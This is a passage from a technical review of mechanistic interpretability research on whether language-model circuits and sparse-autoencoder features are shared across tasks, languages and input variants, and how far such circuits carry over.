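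Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, applied both measures to ten tasks in five models. They designed the tasks to separate the ability a task requires from the words and symbols it contains. For example, one task was to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, another was to calculate "two times one plus three", and a third was to write the symbols out in words without calculating. Each circuit contained the top 2.5% of the model's connections.

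Structural overlap was generally low. It was highest between the two calculation tasks and between the two tasks of converting symbols to words and words to symbols. Calculating with symbols and writing the same symbols out in words did not have especially similar circuits, so the circuits reflect more than the input. Functional overlap revealed clearer differences. These are the faithfulness scores for four of the tasks in Qwen3-8B:

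| Circuit | Calculating with symbols | Calculating with words | Writing symbols out in words | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with symbols | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating with words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing symbols out in words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit found for arithmetic written in symbols works almost as well on arithmetic written in words as the circuit found for words, and vice versa. Neither circuit is useful for subject-verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language models process language and arithmetic largely separately, much as studies suggest the human brain does.

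The separation is clearer in one direction than in the other. In Qwen3-8B, the circuits for the three purely linguistic tasks scored 0.23 to 0.29 on calculating with symbols, which is 38–48% of the score of that task's own circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding circuits scored less than 0.1. The circuit for writing symbols out also did surprisingly well on calculation, which its own task does not require. This may be because a fixed circuit size of 2.5% includes connections that the simpler task does not need. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, the conversion circuits scored lower on other tasks.

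Kisako and colleagues also tested whether a model uses one circuit to parse both sentences and calculations. Parsing was the best candidate for a mechanism that language and arithmetic might share, because both have a nested structure. In one task, the model had to give the first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5. In the other, it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence, such as "students" in "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic parsing circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, where the sentence circuit scored 0.69. The sentence circuit scored 0.18 on arithmetic parsing, where the arithmetic parsing circuit scored 0.57. The arithmetic parsing circuit also did poorly on actual calculation, at 0.24. The researchers suggest that the models may not calculate by parsing the expression step by step, as people would.

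The separation between language and arithmetic is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits for unrelated tasks were almost interchangeable, if the tasks rely on the same general-purpose components but also need connections of their own. Both studies used EAP-IG, but Li and Subramani removed whole components and found that many tasks need the same ones, while Kisako and colleagues kept only selected connections and found that those for one task are often insufficient for another. Kisako and colleagues add that a few shared connections may matter a great deal, so low structural overlap does not show that two circuits work independently.

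Models calculate less accurately with number words than with digits. Qwen3-8B got 91% of the calculations right in symbols and 77% in words, even though the circuit from either version worked about equally well on both. In this model, at least, the lower accuracy with words probably does not come from having an entirely separate circuit for them.

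## Features shared across languages and contexts

Researchers have to separate the features that superposition has mixed together before they can find out what information two languages or tasks share inside a model. They do this mainly with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are small networks trained on the model's activations.

### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds x by adding up one direction per feature:

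fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x′ = c + sum over i of fᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ and bᵢ determine when feature i is active, dᵢ is its direction, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x′‖² + λ × sum over i of fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from only a few of them. This second penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. If x contains a single feature of strength s, along a direction of length 1, the best value for f is s − λ/2. With λ at 1, a feature of strength 3 comes out as 2.5, and one weaker than 0.5 comes out as 0.

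Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Their dictionaries (sets of learned features) had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

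The group used two tests to check whether the features mean anything, since a low loss does not show this. The first is specificity, or whether the supposed concept is present when the feature is active. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated this from 0 to 3. Strong activations nearly always matched the concept, but weak ones did so less reliably. The second test is whether strengthening the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The researchers had more trouble measuring the converse of specificity, which is whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present.

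One feature that passed both tests represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to misspellings in English prose. Strengthening it made the model predict an error message for code that had no errors.

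Anthropic's October 2025 *Circuits Updates* extends this work to pictures made of text, such as ASCII art and images written as SVG code. But Templeton and colleagues chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret, so the examples show that such features exist, but not how common they are.

How general the features look also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all 12, and features became less general as the dictionary grew.

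The penalty on active features may help explain this. If an activation combines "French text" at strength 3 with "bridge" at strength 4, along perpendicular directions, two separate features add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty, but a single feature for "bridge in French text" adds only √(3² + 4²) = 5. A dictionary with spare capacity can therefore lower its loss by splitting a shared feature into language-specific ones, even if the model uses the same direction in every language. A dictionary that is too small may do the opposite and merge features that the model represents separately. Barez and colleagues add that dictionaries can contain duplicate features and that retraining from a different random start can produce different features.

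### Tracing a computation through features

A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point, but not how one feature leads to another. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features can take the place of the block's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

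features in layer k: aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

predicted MLP output in layer m: y′ₘ = sum over k ≤ m of Dₖₘ aₖ

Eₖ is the encoder for layer k, and Dₖₘ is the decoder from layer k to layer m. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The loss again combines reconstruction error, now summed over layers, with a penalty on active features. This penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are.

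A replacement model uses the predicted outputs in place of those of all the MLP blocks. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, because more predictable tokens would have made the test too easy.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model in two ways. They add the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs back in as error nodes, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The corrected version reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. It also makes the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate:

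edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

An attribution graph consists of features and the weighted edges between them. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t covers every path from s to t that goes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but not through another feature. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". As an example with made-up numbers, a feature that promotes "Austin" might have a threshold of 2. A Texas feature with activation 3 and weight 1 contributes 3, and a capital feature with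 activation 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1, for a total of 4. Removing the Texas feature lowers the total to 1, which turns the "Austin" feature off.

Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at the loss of about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because a transcoder can produce the same output through different steps. On one prompt, for example, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed a seven-step chain between features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer.

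Researchers test an attribution graph by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The graph's predictions were fairly accurate one layer after a change but much worse after many layers. The group also usually tried intervening over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. A successful intervention is therefore better evidence for the general direction of an effect than for its exact size.

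Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Some graphs fail because of reconstruction error. For example, when a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

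Other attribution graphs fail because they take the attention patterns as given. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It does not show that the model attends to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the central step in an induction head. Longterm Wiki lists a later Anthropic paper that adds information about attention to attribution graphs.

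### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the attribution graphs for all three prompts, features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness. Most of these features are active in many languages. Separate features detect the prompt's language and help select a word from that language.

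The researchers then replaced each of the three parts:

| Part | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym | synonym features from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Input: small | features for "hot" from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | language features from another prompt | the word for "large" in the new language |

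The first two swaps are the best evidence of sharing, because features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese. They would not have worked there if each language had its own circuit for antonyms. However, the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in their original prompt. The answer changed at a strength of about four in each language, which suggests that the features have a similar role in all three.

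The sharing is also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The graphs leave out an important step, because the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend.

The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's representation is multilingual, but with English as the default output.

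"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests whether features are shared across languages beyond a few prompts by comparing paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each layer, it measures the Jaccard overlap between the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation. Relative to unrelated paragraphs, the overlap is low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle ones.

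The overlap in features between languages was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script from Chinese. Each model needs its own dictionary, so differences between the dictionaries could affect this comparison. But Haiku's dictionary was large, with 30 million features, and larger dictionaries tend to have more specific features, which should have reduced the overlap in Haiku.

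Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for September 2025 reports that the overlap also rises with the length of the text. This could be an artefact, since a longer text has more chances to activate features unrelated to its meaning. To test this, the researchers compared only the first sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph, and then only the last. The last sentences usually shared more features than the first. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the first sentences usually shared more. Both results suggest that the model forms a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, although Anthropic presents them as preliminary.

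### Sharing without English

If English is the default, the shared features might exist only because English dominates the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training their own models, most of them on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language so that the transcoders' features would not favour English.

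The group scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

multilingual score = −(sum over languages of p × ln p) / ln 5

where p is the share of the feature's active texts that are in a given language. A feature that responds only to French scores 0, one that responds equally to French and German scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

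In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. A model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so shared features do not require English. They may require some depth, because models with only four layers had similar scores in all four.

The model trained on 90% English text also predicted Arabic text fairly well, although Arabic made up only 2.5% of its training data. This suggests that what it learned from English helped with Arabic. A comparison with a model trained on the same Arabic text alone would show how much it helped.

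The output language depended mainly on a few features in the last layers, some of which were active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Lindsey and colleagues had changed the output language through features in the first few layers, but Harrasse and colleagues found such early features in only some prompts. When they replaced the late features for one language with those for another, the right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but it usually became the top prediction only after further changes.

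The models performed better in some of the five languages than in others, even though their middle layers shared features across languages. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Arabic, German or Chinese, the features changed most in the last layers, so the weaker performance seems to come largely from turning shared features into words. Arabic also had a problem at the input, because the tokeniser often split its words into small fragments that the first layers, up to layer 3, had to reassemble.

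These models are far smaller than commercial ones, although the researchers found the same pattern across layers in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Subject–verb agreement

Grammar is a harder test of whether languages share features than meaning is, because languages express grammar differently. In "The executives that embarrassed the manager have", the verb must agree with "executives", not the nearer "manager". Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, compared how Gemma 2B chooses the verb in English and Spanish. They patched the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks, then examined single neurons through their weights and their direct effect on the logits, so their results do not depend on a learned dictionary of features.

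The same attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages. Its output at the last position varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. One neuron in the MLP block of the same layer responds to this direction. A positive activation promotes plural verbs such as "are" and suppresses singular ones, and a negative activation does the reverse.

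Ferrando and Costa-jussà then calculated the direction from English sentences alone and used it on Spanish ones:

new head output = old head output ± α × English number direction

Adding it to sentences with a singular subject made the model prefer a plural verb, and subtracting it from sentences with a plural subject made the model prefer a singular one. Its other predictions mostly stayed the same. This is stronger evidence than finding the same head in both circuits, because it shows the head passes on the same information in the same form.

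Some of the later neurons differed, and one MLP block contributed much more in Spanish than in English. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction also weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb, but reversed it only for plural subjects. English and Spanish are fairly similar, and the study covers only Gemma models.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. In the cases tested, 24 of the languages change the verb with the subject, and four, including Chinese and Swedish, do not. English changes it only in the third person singular. The prompts named a verb and a pronoun, and the model had to complete the right form, such as Spanish "hablo" for "I" or "hablas" for "you".

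The group patched one attention head at a time from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured

recovery = (D(patched) − D(corrupted)) / (D(clean) − D(corrupted))

where D is the logit of the verb form that fits the clean prompt minus the logit of the form that fits the corrupted one. If D is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 0 after patching, the head recovers half of the difference. Doing this for every head gives a map of the heads that matter in each language. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the maps for each pair of languages within the same model.

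Languages that change the verb had clearly similar maps, even when they were not closely related. To include the other languages, Gidi and colleagues used a second measure, the rise in the logit of the correct form alone. By this measure, languages that change the verb were much more similar to one another than to those that do not. English became more similar to the first group in the third person singular, where it also has to change the verb. They conclude that sharing depends less on the language than on whether it requires the same grammatical operation.

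Part of this difference may have a simpler explanation. If both pronouns take the same verb form, patching has little to restore, so the resulting map is mostly noise and will not resemble any other map. The low similarity for Chinese or for English "I speak" might then reflect the lack of a task more than a different circuit.

The similarity among the languages that change the verb does not have this problem. In these languages, the important heads also directed about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the others. But the study covers only attention heads, on artificial prompts that the models answered correctly, so it does not show whether the MLP blocks are shared too or whether the results hold for ordinary sentences.

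### An addition feature outside arithmetic

Different kinds of text in one language can also share features. Lindsey and colleagues found an example by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One path estimates that the answer is near 92, while another works out the last digit. The second path relies on a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

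The model needs such lookup features because a single step cannot recognise a sum in general. A feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, so the combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 equals the combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it cannot represent "the sum is 5".

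When the researchers looked for other texts that activate the feature for 6 and 9, they found many that contain no explicit sum:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45.
- In a table of monthly costs, the amount had last risen by $8,940, to $26,880. The same rise again gives $35,820.
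- In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next item was the year of publication. Volume 1 would have appeared in 1960, which puts volume 36 in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

For the journal, the researchers traced the circuit and found five kinds of features that had also appeared in the simple sums, along with features for the founding year. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model is adding the last digits. This is good evidence that the model uses the same feature for sums and for references. For the two tables, they showed only that the feature was active.

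Some interventions on this circuit do not give the expected result. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given the last digit of 6 + 6, which is 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

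The feature need not have come from explicit sums, because the training text presumably contained tables and references too.

The model can also use the same sum for different purposes. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also help to produce 27 when other features indicate that a multiplication follows. The model therefore has to determine what to do with a sum, as well as when to add and which numbers to use. How it does this in tables and references is still unknown.

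## Whether a circuit holds when the input changes

Researchers usually search for a circuit using one kind of prompt, so they need to test separately whether it carries over to other kinds. They can run the circuit alone on the new prompts and see whether it gets the right answers, but it can do so for the wrong reason.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one. If that is all it does, it should fail when both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests this by lengthening the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" in two ways that keep "Mary" as the right answer. One version adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. A second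 version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times.

The table gives the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", averaged over 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "John" repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra sentences make the task harder for the model but hardly affect the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to S2 hacking, their name for a side effect of the test. S2 is their label for the second mention of the subject, here the second "John".

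To run a circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a path to the final position through the duplicate-token and induction heads. That omits little when no other name repeats. On the longer prompts it has the following effects:

1. In the full model, the second "Mary" also sends a signal to the duplicate-token heads. The test replaces this signal with an average, so only the signal from "John" gets through.
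2. One duplicate-token head, which gives the two names about equal weight in the full model, now favours "John". Two induction heads change in the same way.
3. An inhibition head reads from these heads. In the full model it divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".
4. The inhibition head therefore steers the mover heads away from "John", and they copy "Mary".

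The test in effect reveals the answer, so the circuit solves an easier problem than the model does. The researchers let through the signal from only one repeated name, the second "John", which is the wrong name in every prompt.

A circuit can perform well without being faithful. A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, including its uncertainty and mistakes, so a score of 2.59 is a mismatch, just as a low score would be. Someone who checked only for right answers would have concluded that the circuit carries over almost perfectly.

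Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits that GPT-2 Small uses on the longer prompts. They found the same 26 heads and no new ones. The circuits had the original 110 connections plus 10 from the second "Mary", and another 10 when "Mary" occurred a third time. The added connections make the circuit worse at the task, because they lead the inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well, but they bring its performance closer to the model's. On the longest prompts, they reduced the circuit's preference for "Mary" from 3.17 to 0.97, compared with 1.23 for the model.

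So the heads carry over to the new prompts, but the original circuit's fixed set of connections does not. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. Three other inhibition heads favour the second "John" even in the full model. One previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

### Testing 136 pairs of variants

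The 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested came from 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two variants in a pair differed in only one respect, such as the number of names, the word order, or whether the prompt used names or letters. For each variant, the researchers selected the top 5% of the model's connections on 600 prompts and tested them on 200 others. They then calculated

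shortfall from i to j = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

A circuit counted as failing to carry over if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

| Task | Carries over both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
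| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. The most striking failure was in Qwen with eight boxes, where the circuit found on questions about the first box scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box. The circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93 on the same questions. Circuits for boxes further apart in the list also shared fewer connections, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and last.

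In the opposite direction, the circuit for the last box scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, while the circuit found for those questions scored 0.80. This counts as carrying over, because the criterion penalises only shortfalls. But S2 hacking shows that a score above 1 can also mean that a circuit works differently from the model. Another Qwen circuit, found on prompts with eight boxes, scored 1.98 on prompts with two. The count of successes may therefore include circuits that do not explain the model.

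Some of the failures are also doubtful. Qwen's three-box circuit scored 0.47 on prompts with five boxes, compared with 0.98 for the five-box circuit, but it was already poor on three-box prompts, where it scored 0.41. The noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for how much a circuit would change if the researchers repeated the search on fresh examples.

For these reasons, the 86 one-way results are weak evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues say that one mechanism might include the other, or that the two might partly overlap. They put more weight on the seven pairs that failed both ways. Replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X" caused failures both ways in all three models, which suggests that the models handle names and letters somewhat differently. But the shortfalls in these seven pairs range from 54 points to 6, and the smallest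 barely exceeds its floor of 5.3.

Structural overlap did not predict these outcomes well. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that carried over both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even two circuits from separate halves of one variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58.

### One circuit that covers several mechanisms

A circuit can also score well on two kinds of input because it contains a separate mechanism for each, as Rai and colleagues showed by mixing sums and box questions. The contrast was larger in GPT-2 Small, where the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, but a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both.

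This can happen because the search method averages each connection's importance over all the prompts, so connections that matter for only one of the tasks can still rank high enough to enter the circuit. In the circuit for the mixture of sums and box questions, 28% of the connections were also in the separate circuits for both tasks, 15% were only in the one for sums, 55% were only in the one for boxes, and 2% were in neither.

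Mixing does not always have this effect. With a cruder ranking method, one circuit found on sums and box questions scored 0.71 on sums but 0.08 on boxes. But when the effect does occur, it matters for transfer, because researchers could easily mistake the resulting circuit for a mechanism that two tasks share.

To avoid this, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the prompts before searching for circuits:

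1. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the model's answer on each prompt.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total, and compress this record to 20 numbers.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group.

On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion, the method produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs in which neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, although the researchers gave the algorithm the number of variants. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random grouping also produced some separation of this kind in two pairs. For pairs in which at least one variant's circuit had worked on the other, the method was not consistently better than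 random grouping, so its groups are hypotheses that still need testing.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Circuits can also look more different than they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed with their 75 circuits for one copying task that low overlap is weak evidence that a model uses different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small fall into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template, and concludes that the model uses different circuits for different templates.

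Each prompt in that task contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four in their natural proportions. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models.

The circuits at first seemed to specialise by word frequency. In all five models, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands. Circuits also transferred unevenly between bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones.

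The group tested this apparent specialisation by starting with the connections that all five conditions shared and adding those that appeared in only one. If the added connections serve a special mechanism for rare words, say, they should help with rare words and not with others. The measure is

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the condition where the connections were found

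In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. This ratio was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1–3 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialisation" for circuits that differ in structure but not noticeably in what they compute.

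The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy. In the larger models, the core of connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99%. Most of the connections needed for the task are therefore shared by several conditions, although a single search may miss some of them.

Repeated searches also produced different circuits for the same band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three searches, yet the circuits did almost equally well on one another's test prompts. The search tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. If either of two routes is sufficient, the search can remove one but must then keep the other. Small differences between prompts can determine which one remains.

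A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement found similar transfer efficiencies, 94–99% across noun frequencies. But the circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common nouns to rare ones. The direction in which transfer was better in the copying task therefore does not seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

### Keeping connections or whole components

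These results depend on which connections the test keeps. Suppose a head sends information to 50 later components, but the circuit includes only two of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps the two and replaces the other 48 with activations from a corrupted prompt. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because it preserves everything a selected component sends out.

Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions gave about 12% accuracy at edge level and 97% at source level, a difference of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model.

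These figures are for the strict common core, which is incomplete by design. The full circuits in the largest model already reached about 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. But source-level evaluation is a serious problem for tests of carry-over. A circuit that lacks the connections for a new kind of input may still seem to work on it, because the test restores those connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that most circuit studies have used this more permissive source-level evaluation.

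### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

Finding no specialisation means little if the tests could not have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Prompts that differed only in the cue could have different answers.

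Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the group checked whether the rules depended on different parts of the model. In six models, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but not use of the table, and removing MLP blocks impaired use of the table but not copying.

In these six models, the usual procedure found a clear difference:

| Comparison | Jaccard overlap | Transfer efficiency |
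|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches, same rule | 0.79 | – |
| Different rules | 0.21 | −6% |
| Different word frequencies, Pythia models | 0.37–0.76 | 81–97% |

Circuits for the same rule also carried over almost perfectly between searches. When the group tested circuits on the other rule, accuracy fell to 58%, little better than guessing between the two rules' answers.

This positive control makes the result for word frequency much more convincing. It shows that the procedure can tell apart two mechanisms that use largely different components, but not that it can tell apart two that use the same components in different ways. Because each connection in these circuits is either present at every word position or absent from all of them, the procedure could miss a difference like the one between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

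### How many circuits can one task have?

Even the same prompts can yield different circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty on connections they had already used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the distinct connections across both. Each circuit produced the right name every time when the rest of the model's connections were set to zero.

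Further searches found 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One circuit had only three connections, and the researchers could remove any of the three from the model and still find other good circuits. They conclude that a discovered circuit is only one of the valid ways to do the task.

Each of these circuits can do the task alone, but it is less clear that the model normally uses all of them. Removing either of the first two from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit was still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are very important or the rest of the model interferes with the remaining circuit.

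### Reconciling the results

Rai et al. and Bayat Makou et al. reach different conclusions partly because they changed the input in different ways. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying task the same, and the model can find the target in the same place. Asking about the eighth box instead of the first may require the model to look elsewhere and distinguish the right box from more alternatives, so different mechanisms are more plausible in that case.

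*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studthe way an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. Here too, circuits carried over well after a small change in input, as those for low and high numbers worked well on each other's prompts. Small circuits carried over less reliably between a model and its instruction-tuned version, so further training can change which connections matter even when the prompts stay the same.

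The two groups also used different measures. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly counted correct answers, whereas Rai and colleagues measured how far the model scored the correct answer above the alternatives. A circuit can lose a fifth of that margin and still give the right answer every time, so lower faithfulness doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy.

The copying experiment helps to interpret the 86 one-way results. Its circuits also carried over better in one direction, by up to 20 points, although the other tests found no sign of different mechanisms. A larger circuit may simply include more of the connections that both variants need. Circuit size less easily explains the seven pairs that failed in both directions, but those pairs were very different from the two rules in the positive control. Their circuits still scored between 0.39 and 0.96 on the other variant, which suggests that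 the variants share much of their mechanism and differ in part of it.

Rai and colleagues could test whether the two variants really use different circuits by repeating each search several times, then adding the connections specific to one variant to those that both share. If the added connections helped both variants equally, the apparent difference would probably come from the search. If they helped only one, that would be much better evidence of a mechanism specific to that variant.

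The reverse problem, where what looks like one circuit contains several mechanisms, could also affect the evidence for phantom specialisation, because a shared core might contain different routes for different words. Bayat Makou and colleagues partly addressed this by copying the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one frequency band into a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, and matching the bands made almost no difference. However, these results come from late layers, where the stream may already contain the finished answer. Two different mechanisms would also pass this test if they represented their answers in the same way.

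### Tests for a shared mechanism

A group of neurons that matters for many inputs may still do nothing specific to the task. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that affected how a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The same 12 neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for ten new ones.

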